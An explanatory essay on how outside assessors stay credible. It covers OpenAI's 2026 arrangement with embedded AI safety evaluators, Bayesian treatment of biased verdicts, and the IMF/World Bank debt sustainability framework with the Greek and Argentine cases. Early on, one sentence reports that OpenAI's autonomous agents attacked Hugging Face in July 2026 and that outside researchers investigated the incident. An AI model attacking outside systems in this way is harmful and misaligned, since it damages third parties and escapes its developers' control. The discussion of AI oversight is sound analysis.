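# Independent assessors of disputed claims, from sovereign debt to AI risk

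## What makes an outside assessment believable to people who want opposite verdicts?

An outside assessment is a judgment on a claim by someone other than the person or organisation that made it. Auditors check company accounts, laboratories test consumer products, and international lenders judge whether a government can repay its debts. People turn to an outsider when they can't check a claim themselves and have reason to doubt the party making it. When the verdict decides who bears a loss, the people waiting for it want different answers, and whichever side is disappointed will look for a reason to distrust the assessor.

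Suppose a government tells its bondholders that it can no longer pay them in full. Whether they must accept less will turn on a debt sustainability analysis, a forecast of whether the government can service its debt. The government hopes the forecast comes out badly, because a verdict of "unsustainable" supports its request for relief. The bondholders hope for "sustainable" and full payment. (The interests can also run the other way: a government afraid of losing its access to markets may want to hear that its debt is sound.)

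A similar conflict has arisen over AI. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed agreements under which four research organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) are to examine its internal models and safety measures. OpenAI stands to gain a great deal of money if its systems are judged safe enough to train and release, while the public would bear much of the harm if that judgment were wrong. Commentators disagreed about the arrangement within days. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objected that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual researchers and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the four organisations credible but the terms weaker than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Bak-Coleman (2026),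 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, distrusted the evaluators because of who funds them. All three were arguing about whether to believe the evaluators' future findings.

The assessor is the person or body that judges someone else's claim and reports a verdict. The assessed party is the government, company or developer whose claim or condition the assessor judges. A relying party is anyone who acts on the verdict, such as a creditor, a regulator or the public.

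### Independence, competence and credibility

An assessor's independence depends on who can influence the verdict. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for a body that would judge AI companies' answers about who controls their systems, reduces the test to two questions: who can remove a member, and who pays them. The proposal also bars funders from seeing a judgment before publication, unless they are the organisation being judged. Outsiders can check facts like these without knowing what the assessor found. An assessor can also be independent of one party but not another, as when a panel that creditors appoint is free of the debtor's influence but may not be free of theirs.

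Even without interference, an assessor may not be competent enough to reach the right verdict, and assessors of AI often aren't. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the setting of the test. When researchers from METR and Redwood investigated an attack in July 2026 by OpenAI's autonomous agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they faced a more basic problem that complete independence from OpenAI would not have solved. They had so much material to read that, according to Mother Jones, they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

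Credibility is whether the people relying on a verdict believe it, and it can differ from one reader to the next. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, published in September 2026 by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations, sets out what assessments need in order to be credible, including independence, transparency and protection from interference. Bak-Coleman applies the demand for independence to the Forum's own members. He argues that many of them grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in catastrophic AI risk, and that the same names recur on their boards. Those ties don't show that anyone has distorted a verdict. But a reader who suspects the evaluators of sharing an outlook won't be reassured by a better contract with OpenAI, because OpenAI's influence is only part of the concern.

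A public that trusts a captured or incompetent assessor is worse informed than one that trusts nobody, so trust in an assessor needs to be justified. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors who are both independent and expert, and describes the goal as justified confidence, including among people who are strongly sceptical of AI companies.

### Six powers over an assessment

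Anyone who wants to influence a verdict can usually do so without ordering the assessor to change it. Six powers give the opportunity.

1. Appointing the assessor. Whoever chooses can pick one with a reputation for leniency, and can decline to invite a harsh one back.
2. Paying it. An assessor that needs the next fee has a reason not to give offence.
3. Setting the criteria, meaning the measures, assumptions and thresholds by which the assessor judges a claim true or false. With a lower threshold, the same facts pass.
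4. Granting access to evidence. Assessors can't report what they never saw.
5. Controlling publication. If the assessed party can withhold or cut bad results, readers see a flattering selection.
6. Deciding what follows from the verdict. An assessor may soften a finding that would set off a default or cancel a product, and the assessed party can ignore a finding that sets off nothing.

Several of these powers affected the Hugging Face investigation. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October 2026, OpenAI first planned to have the researchers on site for two days. They ended up with six days over three visits, but received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI then redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers stood by their findings and said that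 nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting and redacting. The first power thus influenced the report without any threat from OpenAI, because OpenAI or another developer would decide whether to invite outsiders next time.

The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories would rule out any reward that depends on the findings, along with other significant business between evaluator and developer. These rules don't address the more common problem of assessors who depend on getting the next engagement, which is presumably why Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying them. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors define their own measures, so that an audit doesn't simply confirm that a company met a standard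 it chose itself. Governments can also control the criteria, and someone who hasn't seen them can't tell what a pass means. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that more than two dozen organisations from left and right urged the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models before wide release.

Control over which results are published can bias an assessment even when every result is honest. BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls "unreliable" AI leaderboard rankings a "crisis" in the field* describes a 2025 dispute over LM Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities accused it of letting large developers test many versions privately and withdraw the weak scores. By their count, Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model before release. LM Arena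 denied treating anyone unfairly and said its policy on pre-release testing had long been public. If the researchers are right, developers could keep only their best score, and the best of 27 noisy scores tends to be higher than the model deserves.

The power over consequences is easy to overlook because no one uses it until the assessor has finished. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI developer, with access to its models, data and staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

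### What a known leaning does to a verdict

Few assessors are free of all six kinds of influence, so a relying party needs a way to discount a verdict without ignoring it. It can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The party expresses its belief in the claim as odds, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the verdict is if the claim is true than if it is false.

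Suppose a reader thinks a debt is equally likely to be sustainable or unsustainable. Assessor A says "sustainable" for 90% of sustainable debts and 20% of unsustainable ones. Assessor B leans towards that verdict and gives it for 95% of sustainable debts and 80% of unsustainable ones. If A says "sustainable", the odds that the debt is sustainable become 90 to 20, and the reader should be 82% sure that it is. If B says it, the odds become only 95 to 80, and the reader should be 54% sure, barely more than the 50% they started with.

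Assessor A gives the verdict "unsustainable" for 80% of unsustainable debts and 10% of sustainable ones, so it is eight times as likely to give that verdict when a debt is unsustainable as when it is sustainable. Assessor B gives it for 20% and 5% respectively, so it is four times as likely to do so.

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the debt is sustainable, after "sustainable" | 82% | 54% |
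| Chance the debt is unsustainable, after "unsustainable" | 89% | 80% |
| How often the assessor says "unsustainable" | 45% | 12.5% |

A verdict against an assessor's known leaning keeps most of its force, even among parties who distrust each other. Suppose the bondholders believe the assessor is A, while the government is convinced it is B. If the verdict is "sustainable", their confidence in it differs widely, at 82% and 54% respectively. If it is "unsustainable", they largely agree, at 89% and 80%.

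Real disputants rarely start at even odds. Suppose the bondholders are 80% sure that the debt is sustainable, the government is only 20% sure, and both know what kind of assessor they have. If A says "sustainable", the bondholders move to 95% and the government to 53%, so the gap narrows from 60 points to 42. If B says it, they move to 83% and 23%, and the gap stays at 60 points.

This reassurance has two limits. First, B rules against its leaning in only one case out of eight and passes four-fifths of the unsustainable debts, so a reader waiting for a surprising verdict from B usually won't get one. Second, the discount works only for a reader who knows about B's leaning. Someone who mistakes B for A will be 82% confident when the evidence supports only 54%.

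### When a biased adviser is the better choice

In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) asked how a rational decision maker should use imperfect advice. He found that under certain conditions she should seek out advisers who already lean her way, even if biased advice is no cheaper than neutral advice and has no value in itself. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts the decision maker to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's can't.

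A third assessor, C, shows how that can be. C says "sustainable" of 99% of sustainable debts and 60% of unsustainable ones. Consider a lender who is 90% sure that a debt is sustainable and will act on whichever possibility she thinks is more likely. If A says "unsustainable", she is still 53% sure that the debt is sustainable. She would make the same decision whatever A said, so A's advice is worthless to her. If C says "unsustainable", her confidence falls to 18% and she changes her decision. Yet C is less accurate than A when sustainable and unsustainable debts are equally common, with about 70% of verdicts correct against A's 85%.

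Calvert's result assumes that the decision maker knows the adviser's tendencies and maximises her own expected benefit, and that the adviser doesn't adjust the advice to her likely reaction. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, drop the last assumption and let the adviser speak strategically. They still find that a policy maker who only wants to learn does best with an adviser who shares her leaning. When a parliament more sceptical than she is must also approve the project, her best choice of adviser can shift towards the sceptics.

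Suppose the unknown merit of a project lies anywhere between −10 and 10, with every value equally likely. The policy maker adds a private benefit of 4, so she wants the project whenever its merit exceeds −4. The member of parliament with the deciding vote subtracts 4. An adviser who shares the policy maker's view endorses any project with merit above −4, so the projects he endorses have an average merit of 3. The member of parliament values that at −1 and votes no. An adviser with no leaning endorses only projects with positive merit, which average 5, so the member votes yes. By using this adviser, the policy maker gives up the projects with merit between −4 and 0, which she would have liked. Similarly, a developer or debtor who wants to convince an opponent should pick an assessor closer to the opponent's view, and accept that this assessor will sometimes refuse a verdict that a friendlier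 one would have given. Letterie and Swank assume that all advisers are equally competent and that everyone knows their leanings.

Other theorists reach different advice by changing their assumptions about how an adviser goes wrong. Montanari and Nunnari (2019) model sources that report truthfully when they know the answer and name their favourite when they don't. If two sources are equally reliable, the reader should consult the one that shares her expectation; the opposing source is better only if it is sufficiently more reliable. Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz (2020), in *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent*, use another model of error and find the reverse, that a reader makes the fewest mistakes with sources biased against what she already thinks likely. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader with two advisers, one aligned with her and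 the other better informed but more biased. Sometimes the leader should dismiss the aligned adviser, because his presence would make the better-informed one less truthful. It seems hard to draw a general rule from these models about which bias to prefer, but in all of them a reader has to know both which way an assessor leans and how the assessor behaves when the evidence is thin.

### Two experts who pull in opposite directions

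If a single neutral assessor is hard to find, the parties could each bring their own. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, analyse a decision maker who consults two biased experts in turn. Consulting the second expert never helps if both lean the same way, but it always helps if they lean in opposite directions, since each has an interest in correcting the other's exaggeration. One round of advice still doesn't bring out everything the experts know, but a longer debate in which they can answer each other makes full disclosure possible.

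These assumptions are strong, because both experts know the truth completely, the decision maker knows which way each of them leans, and neither is penalized for lying. Real assessors gather evidence separately and make honest mistakes, a situation that *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) examines. Conflicting reports from two experts with exactly the same information prove that someone is being untruthful, though not always who, but a conflict may prove nothing when each expert has gathered evidence alone. A penalty for false reports can partly replace comparing the reports. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), which also has two equally informed experts with conflicting interests, starts from the observation that if the penalty for misreporting were prohibitive, the decision maker could rely on the experts and always choose correctly.

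In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to embed several evaluation organisations with differing viewpoints and to let them say where their conclusions differ. Krishna and Morgan's model supports the request for different viewpoints more than the request for several organisations. A reader who shares Bak-Coleman's suspicion could fairly argue that four assessors with one outlook count for fewer than four, unless they examine different things. OpenAI's four do, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), so each can add facts that the others lack, whatever their leaning. Two experts with opposing leanings, however, must see the same evidence, since a creditors' expert who has never seen the government's books can't expose an exaggeration in them.

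## How do the IMF and World Bank decide whether a country's debt is sustainable?

When a government can't pay its debts, either side may produce a forecast of its own. Henning (2026), in *Getting Debt Sustainability Analysis Right*, mentions that Argentina did so in 2020 and Zambia in 2023, and that the investment company BlackRock has reportedly done something similar as a holder of distressed bonds. Such forecasts may shape what one party argues for. Decisions about lending and debt relief, however, rest on the analysis of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and the World Bank, which finances development. Since 2005 the two institutions have shared a framework for low-income countries. (The IMF has a separate one for countries that can borrow on financial markets.)

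### What depends on the verdict

The IMF doesn't lend to a government whose debt it judges unsustainable unless the government and its creditors take steps to restore sustainability. Without this rule, the IMF could lend money that the country uses to pay its earlier creditors and then can't repay. So the IMF's judgment determines whether it demands a restructuring as a condition of its loan, as debt campaigners point out in Creamer Media's *Improving the IMF and World Bank's Debt Sustainability Framework for Low-Income Countries* (2025).

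In a restructuring, the analysis also determines how much relief the creditors must give. Suppose a country with a GDP of $20 billion owes $16 billion, or 80% of GDP, and the negotiators agree to bring the debt down to the framework's limit. If the limit is 55% of GDP, the country can carry $11 billion, so the creditors give up $5 billion. If the limit is 35%, they give up $9 billion. The framework contains both limits, with the higher one for stronger countries. In a real negotiation, budget surpluses and growth would provide part of the reduction over several years, but the creditors would still stand to lose much more money under the lower limit.

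A country's risk rating can matter long before anyone discusses default. According to the IMF's *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026), a paper by IMF and World Bank staff, a high-risk rating makes some of the poorest countries eligible for World Bank grants instead of loans. The African Development Bank and other development banks have also linked their lending policies to the ratings. Private lenders pay attention to them too, according to the *Joint civil society policy brief* (2025). A high-risk rating may therefore make it more expensive for a government to borrow elsewhere, even if it brings World Bank grants.

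### The debt equation

Economists usually measure a government's debt as a percentage of GDP. Interest makes this ratio rise, while economic growth makes it fall, because the same debt becomes smaller relative to the economy. The ratio also falls if the government runs a primary surplus, meaning that it collects more than it spends on everything except interest. Together these give the debt equation:

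next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) − primary surplus

If a country has debt at 100% of GDP, an interest rate of 5% and growth of 3%, its debt ratio next year, before any surplus, would be 100 × 1.05/1.03, or about 101.9%. The government needs a primary surplus of about 1.9% of GDP to keep the ratio at 100%. If growth is only 2%, the ratio would rise to 102.9%, and the government would need a surplus of 2.9%, about half as large again.

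Forecast errors of this size add up. If the government plans for 3% growth and runs the 1.9% surplus every year, but growth is only 2%, debt reaches about 111% of GDP after ten years. An assessor who wanted a more favorable verdict could get it by forecasting slightly higher growth, and nobody could prove the forecast wrong for years.

The equation shows what surplus a government needs, but not whether the government can achieve it. Parliament may refuse to raise taxes, or spending cuts may cause protests. The IMF and World Bank therefore include political feasibility in their definition. In the IMF paper, debt is unsustainable when no politically and economically feasible policies offer a reasonable prospect of resolving the country's debt problems without a restructuring.

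### From past crises to thresholds

The equation also doesn't show what level of debt is too high. Some countries default with fairly little debt, while others carry a lot without apparent difficulty. The framework's designers looked for a level in the record of past crises using probit regressions, which are statistical models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event. Here the event is a country falling into debt distress, and its probability is estimated from factors such as the country's debt, its growth, and the strength of its policies and institutions.

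The economists used these estimates to set thresholds, or debt levels above which they consider the probability of distress unacceptably high. A lower threshold flags more countries that are heading for a crisis, but also more that aren't. The economists chose thresholds that would keep both missed crises and false alarms low, but they couldn't decide on purely technical grounds how many false alarms are worth one missed crisis.

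The framework has thresholds for four measures of external debt, which is what the country owes to foreigners. Two compare total external debt with GDP and with exports. The other two compare debt service, meaning the interest and repayments due in a given year, with exports and with government revenue. Exports matter because a country generally has to repay foreign lenders in foreign currency, much of which it earns by selling goods abroad. A fifth measure compares all public debt, domestic and external, with GDP.

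The totals are present values. The framework discounts future payments at 5% a year, so later payments count for less. Suppose a development bank lends $100 million for twenty years at 1% interest, with the principal due at the end. The loan's present value is about $50 million, so it adds about half as much to the country's measured debt as a commercial loan of the same size at 5%. Discounting makes sense for governments that borrow cheaply from official lenders, but it makes less difference as they turn to commercial ones, as many low-income countries have done.

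The thresholds also depend on how much debt a country can carry. IMF and World Bank staff calculate a composite indicator, a weighted average of the World Bank's score for the country's policies and institutions, its economic growth, its reserves of foreign currency, the money its citizens send home from abroad, and growth in the world economy. The averages cover five past years and five forecast years. According to the result, the country's debt-carrying capacity counts as weak, medium or strong. Henning gives these thresholds for two of the measures:

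| Debt-carrying capacity | External debt service, as % of exports | Present value of all public debt, as % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 35% |
| Medium | 15% | 55% |
| Strong | 21% | 70% |

A country that will spend 13% of its export earnings on external debt service in each of the next ten years stays below the 15% threshold if it has medium capacity, but exceeds the 10% threshold every year if it has weak capacity, even with the same loans, exports and payment dates. A country near the border between two groups could therefore pass or fail because of a small change in its institutional score or growth forecast. An optimistic growth forecast helps it twice, by raising its capacity score and by lowering its projected ratio of debt to GDP.

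That danger seems to have been limited in practice. The IMF paper reports little evidence that countries' capacity ratings are unstable, and says that moves between groups haven't significantly affected final risk ratings. But it also says that a sudden change of threshold can produce abrupt changes in the budget advice a government receives.

### Stress tests and the risk rating

Staff forecast the debt measures for ten years under a baseline, which is the course of events they expect, and then under less favourable assumptions. The framework in use in 2026 has seven standard stress tests, along with others for countries exposed to particular risks. A breach counts against a country only if it happens more than once in the ten years.

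Three ratings follow mechanically from the results:

- Low risk, if the country stays within its thresholds in the baseline and in every stress test.
- Moderate risk, if it breaches a threshold only in a stress test.
- High risk, if it breaches a threshold in the baseline.

A country that has already run into serious trouble with its payments is classed as "in debt distress".

The country with debt service at 13% of exports is rated high risk if its capacity is weak. If its capacity is medium, its rating depends on the stress tests. If one test assumes that exports fall by 15%, debt service rises to 13/0.85, or about 15.3%, of exports. That is just above the threshold for medium capacity, so the country is rated moderate risk unless its exports recover within a year.

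### Where staff judgment comes in

No regression includes everything relevant about a country. A government may have large savings that the debt measures leave out, or may have just lost control of its main export region. The rules therefore let IMF and World Bank staff depart from their model's result, which is called using staff judgment. Henning reports that they do this in about 20% of low-income cases. They must give specific reasons, but he finds that their use of judgment is often opaque and that conclusions are sometimes inconsistent between countries.

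In the IMF paper, staff review their own use of judgment and find that it has generally improved outcomes for countries that differ from the typical low-income country. But they also find that using it to account for distant, long-term problems has produced more warnings that were not followed by a crisis.

Staff issue one finding on the risk of debt distress and another on whether the debt is sustainable. A country can be at high risk and still have sustainable debt, if staff believe its government could get out of trouble through feasible reforms or new financing. Under the rules in force in 2026, no model produces the finding on sustainability, so the process is less mechanical than the 20% figure may suggest. Staff decide after looking at how large and persistent the breaches are. Judgment therefore plays a limited part in the risk rating but the main part in the sustainability finding,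 which can force creditors to take a loss. This clearly leaves room for political pressure, though whether such pressure influences staff is a separate question.

### How often are the warnings right?

Henning puts false alarms and missed crises at about one-third of cases each. It isn't obvious how reliable this makes any particular warning. If 20 out of 100 countries are heading for debt distress, and his figures are rates within each group, then about a third of the 20 get no warning and about a third of the other 80 get a false one.

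| | Heading for distress | Not heading for distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| No warning | 7 | 53 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Only about 13 of the 40 countries with a warning are really heading for distress. Even so, a warning raises the probability of distress from 20% to 33%, and the absence of one lowers it to 11%. By Bayes' rule, a warning doubles the odds of distress, while a negative verdict from the fairly accurate Assessor A in the earlier example multiplied the odds by eight.

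The share of correct alarms also depends on how common distress is. If only 10 of the 100 countries were heading for distress and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than one in five alarms would be correct.

The institutions' own figures look quite different. The IMF paper reports that since the current framework took effect in 2018, every country newly classed as in debt distress had been rated high-risk in a recent analysis. But a country rated high-risk had only about a 5% chance of falling into distress within two years. Both results are probably due to staff rating so many countries high-risk. More than a third have that rating in any given year, so staff will miss few crises, but most of their warnings will be wrong in the short run.

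The paper defends the 5% figure by arguing that warnings lead governments to act. Of the 16 high-risk countries that were due to breach a threshold within five years, 15 were carrying out reforms under an IMF programme. This defence is reasonable but difficult to test, because the record looks the same whether reforms prevented a crisis or none was coming. Another weakness of the test is that staff count a country as distressed when the framework's own rating puts it in that class, so the institutions are checking one of their ratings against another.

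The paper also concedes that the size of the high-risk group is a problem. Some countries are in it only because of breaches forecast for the distant future, so the rating can exaggerate their near-term risk. Lenders who rely on the rating mechanically may refuse credit or demand harsher terms.

### Who supplies the figures?

These assessments depend on knowing what the country owes, and staff get that information largely from its government. Governments differ in how completely they report, particularly on the debts of state-owned companies, and borrowing outside the central budget has increased. To allow for missing debts, staff can run a stress test in which the government suddenly has to take on additional liabilities. The test helps much less with debts a government has deliberately concealed than with gaps that staff suspect.

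In 2023 the IMF approved a lending programme of about $1.8 billion for Senegal, when its analysis put the country at moderate risk of debt distress. A new government took office in 2024 and announced that its predecessor had understated the country's debts and deficits. In February 2025 Senegal's Court of Auditors, the state body that examines public accounts, put central government debt at the end of 2023 at 99.7% of GDP, compared with an earlier figure of 74.4%. The IMF halted payments under the programme.

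An error of that size affects every later step. With interest at 5% and growth at 3%, a government needs a primary surplus of 1.4% of GDP to hold its debt at 74.4%, and 1.9% to hold it at 99.7%. The forecast of debt service also omits payments on the hidden debts. If past deficits were larger than reported, the government starts further from the surplus it needs.

Senegal's former government could still borrow, so it benefited from looking financially healthy. The IMF and World Bank had expert staff, an established method and no obvious wish to be deceived, but these couldn't make up for false accounts. The full debt came to light because Senegal changed its government, which an assessor can't arrange.

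### The 2026 reform

In June 2026, staff published proposals to revise the framework, which last had a major review in 2017. The IMF's board reviewed the proposals on 9 September, and the World Bank approved the revised framework on 15 September, according to allAfrica (2026). The revised framework will take effect in the second half of 2027. According to Channel Africa's *IMF strengthens debt sustainability framework for low-income countries*, it will apply to country documents that go to the IMF's board after the 2027 summer recess, so verdicts will follow the older rules until then.

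One reason for the review was the quality of the forecasts. The IMF paper found the short- and medium-term ones fairly accurate, though the shock of COVID-19 makes this hard to judge. At longer horizons it found some optimism bias in the forecasts of exports and government revenue. Both are denominators in the measures of debt service, so if they are too high, a country's burden looks too light. The earlier example shows how little error it takes: if exports turn out 15% below the forecast, debt service that was supposed to take 13% of them takes 15.3%. As with any known leaning, a long-term forecast that shows trouble in spite of it deserves extra weight. (Boston University researchers have a different complaint, that the framework is biased against investment.)

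Under the reform, staff will have more tools for checking whether forecasts of growth, exports and revenue are realistic. They will also give each country's debt data a confidence rating, reflecting how complete, transparent and reliable the data are. The IMF's directors asked that the rating not unfairly penalise countries that are making a real effort to report better. The rating would warn readers about known gaps, but it would be less useful against a government like Senegal's former one unless staff already had grounds for suspicion.

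The reform also changes what staff measure. The existing rating doesn't distinguish countries under some financial pressure from countries that can't recover without a restructuring. Staff proposed separate assessments of stress from external debt, stress from public debt as a whole, and unsustainable debt. For public debt as a whole, they would use face value, the amount owed, instead of present value. They would also look at how much the government has to borrow each year and how much of its revenue goes to interest. A high-risk rating would indicate what kind of trouble is likely and when.

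The most important change for creditors in the staff proposal is the first statistical model of unsustainability. The model has three versions, each using a different measure of debt to estimate the probability that a country's debt is unsustainable. If any of the three probabilities reaches a cut-off, the signal is "unsustainable". If the cut-off were 20%, for example, results of 12%, 15% and 22% would be enough. Staff would run the model only for countries already in distress or at high risk, and they would still make the final decision by judgment, using indicators such as the gap between the country's primary balance and the primary surplus that would stabilise its debt. A country that needs a surplus of 1.9% of GDP and is running a primary deficit of 1% would have to improve its balance by 2.9 percentage points.

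Staff also argued for the model on grounds other than accuracy. They thought it could be harder to build consensus in a restructuring without a clear mechanical signal. This is plausible, since creditors who distrust the staff's discretion might accept a result from a published formula that applies to every country. At the least, they could see where staff had departed from the formula and ask why.

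For now, however, the IMF will withhold both the model's probability thresholds and the signals it produces for individual countries. Shafaq News' *IMF, World Bank revise debt risk assessments* reports that most IMF directors supported this while the IMF gains experience with the method. There is a serious case for caution because the model is untested and, as the staff paper warns, a false signal of unsustainability could come true if lenders saw it and cut the country off. For the same reason, staff wanted to set the cut-offs so that this model would raise fewer false alarms than the models of debt stress.

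But the delay makes the model much less useful for building trust. A bondholder told that a country's debt is unsustainable, or a government that didn't get the relief it wanted, won't be able to check whether staff followed the model or overruled it. If the IMF publishes the thresholds and past signals once it has tested the method, outsiders will be able to compare them with what staff decided and what happened to the countries afterwards.

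## Do lenders bend the verdict on debt?

The IMF has a stake in its own verdicts, which may add to creditors' and debtors' worries about staff judgment. It lends to the governments it assesses and expects them to repay it before anyone else, an arrangement known as preferred creditor status. The member countries that own the IMF have interests too. Each contributes capital, called its quota, and has votes on the board roughly in proportion. The United States has the most, about a sixth of the total. Governments with large voting shares have often lent to the country in trouble, or have banks that did.

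The IMF's rule against lending to a government with unsustainable debt is supposed to restrain lenders. In *The Practice of Sovereign Debt Sustainability Analysis*, Guzmán and Stiglitz (2024) argue that it instead puts pressure on the forecast, because when powerful members want a loan, staff will choose assumptions that make the debt look sustainable. Martín Guzmán was Argentina's economy minister in 2020, during its negotiations with bondholders, so he has a personal interest in showing that the IMF had been too optimistic. But IMF insiders have since described how the institution reached its verdicts on Argentina, so the argument can be tested without relying on him.

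An optimistic verdict can shift losses from some creditors to others. Suppose a country owes bondholders $100 billion and can carry only $80 billion. If it restructures at once, each bondholder loses 20%. Now suppose the IMF declares the debt sustainable and lends $30 billion, which the government uses to repay bonds as they fall due. The country still owes $100 billion, but it owes $30 billion of that to the IMF, which expects full repayment. When the country later restructures, the bondholders who were already repaid lose nothing, and the rest have to give up $20 billion of the $70 billion they are owed, or 29%.

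Once the IMF has lent, its seniority can also bias it toward finding the debt unsustainable. Because the IMF is repaid before other creditors, such a finding costs them money and makes its own repayment safer, although it embarrasses whoever approved the loan. The IMF's likely bias, and how much a reader should discount its verdict, therefore depend on whether a loan is still awaiting approval.

### Greece in 2010

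The IMF has special rules for what it calls exceptional access, meaning loans above its normal limits. In 2010 these rules required a high probability that the borrower's debt was sustainable. Greece could no longer afford to borrow from markets, and euro-area governments and the IMF were preparing to lend it €110 billion, including €30 billion from the IMF. IMF staff couldn't say that Greece's debt was sustainable with high probability, so under the rules Greece would have had to restructure its debt first. European governments feared that losses on Greek bonds would spread panic to other indebted countries and to the banks that had lent to them.

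The IMF's board added an exception to the rule for cases with a high risk of "systemic" spillovers, meaning damage to the financial system beyond the country itself, and in May 2010 it approved the loan without a restructuring. Two years later the remaining private bondholders had to accept a cut of more than half the face value of their bonds anyway, after Greece had repaid others in full.

This was influence over a decision, but not obviously over a forecast. Staff had recorded their doubts, and the board used a different power, that of deciding what follows from the verdict. It's also hard to say that the board was wrong to worry about contagion, only twenty months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

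The IMF abolished the systemic exception in January 2016. The revised rules have a middle category, known at the IMF as the grey zone, for debt that is "sustainable but not with high probability". A country in the grey zone can get a large loan without a restructuring, provided that financing from other sources improves the outlook and gives the IMF's money enough protection. A board that wanted to lend to a doubtful debtor could therefore no longer cite the danger for everyone else, and needed staff to place the debt in the grey zone or better. If Guzmán and Stiglitz are right, the pressure should then have shifted to how staff classified the debt.

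### Argentina in 2018

Argentina was the first country to get a large loan while in the grey zone. In June 2018, after investors had begun to pull their money out, the IMF's board approved a three-year programme of $50 billion. In October it raised the amount to $57 billion, which was 1,227% of Argentina's quota, according to *Argentina* (2021), an evaluation by IMF staff. The programme collapsed after President Mauricio Macri lost a primary election in August 2019. By then Argentina had received almost $45 billion, and the IMF had completed four of the twelve planned reviews.

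De Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía (2024) give the fullest account of the decisions in *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy in the 2018 Stand-By Arrangement for Argentina*, a background paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office. They read confidential documents and interviewed staff, board members and Argentine officials.

Their account of the first verdict complicates the charge that the IMF judged its borrower too favourably. The debt model initially gave the best result, "sustainable with high probability", and IMF staff used their judgment to lower this to the grey zone. The staff wanted to be careful with a new policy and thought that a later upgrade would send a strong signal. Their caution had little effect, however, because Argentina could still have the loan. The IMF also did little to press for money from other sources. Two regional development banks pledged about $6 billion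 between them.

The growth forecast is more troubling. Argentina's government wanted to show positive growth when it asked for the loan, while staff preferred a lower forecast that the country could beat. Management settled the disagreement by asking staff to find a reasonable scenario within the government's range. Staff then spoke more frankly to certain board members about the risks to that scenario, including those to the debt, so some of the people voting on the loan had a less optimistic view than the public did.

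By October the programme was in trouble and the IMF's departments were openly divided. Four of them, including the strategy and research departments, thought Argentina should restructure its debt before it got more money. The strategy department considered the debt close to unsustainable. The Western Hemisphere department believed that a redesigned programme could work, and that restructuring would probably bring political and economic upheaval.

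Staff offered management three options: stop the programme, double it to at least $100 billion, or redesign it. One version of the redesign would have cut the programme to about $10 billion and forced a restructuring. Management chose the larger version, without a restructuring. It also repeatedly asked for the debt analysis to be rerun with different assumptions. Critics on the staff thought management was fitting the forecast to the loan. Others thought it was worried that the analysis was proving unreliable.

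The debt stayed in the grey zone through all four reviews. Staff had used their judgment to lower the verdict in June, and now used it to keep the verdict from falling further as growth slowed and the peso weakened. Before the fourth review, the strategy department told management in a memo that the programme didn't comply with the lending policy. The department's review officers were reluctant to sign off, but its director approved the review.

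De Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía report significant political pressure from some member countries. They also found that management shielded staff from it, and senior staff said they had based their recommendations on economic merits. Interviews given after a programme has failed deserve some caution, since opponents are likely to remember their doubts better than supporters do. The memo was written before the collapse, so hindsight could not have affected it.

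De Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía found no evidence that the IMF had violated its policy. In its summary of the earlier staff evaluation, the IMF (2021) likewise reported that it had followed its procedures but that the programme hadn't met its objectives. The finding of no violation defends the IMF less than it seems to, because de Las Casas and Pérez-Verdía also judged the lending criteria too vague and too open to judgment, and such criteria are difficult to violate.

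Some of the pressure came from the debtor, which was asking the IMF for the same verdict that its bondholders wanted. Macri had promised to respect property rights, and his government considered both a restructuring and controls on capital leaving the country unacceptable. According to the Buenos Aires Times, the staff evaluation argued that an early debt operation with capital controls could have made the programme more robust. It added that the need for a debt operation hadn't been clear at the start, and that Macri's government had later ruled one out.

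### The reversal in 2020

In March 2020 IMF staff concluded in a stand-alone technical note that Argentina needed substantial debt relief from its private creditors. Eight months earlier they had still placed the debt in the grey zone.

Events can explain some of the reversal. A large share of Argentina's debt was in foreign currency, and the peso fell sharply after the August primary. If a country has debt of 80% of GDP, three-quarters of it in dollars, a 25% rise in the real price of the dollar takes that debt to 95% of GDP without any new borrowing. So a forecaster who was honest in July could still have reached a different verdict by March.

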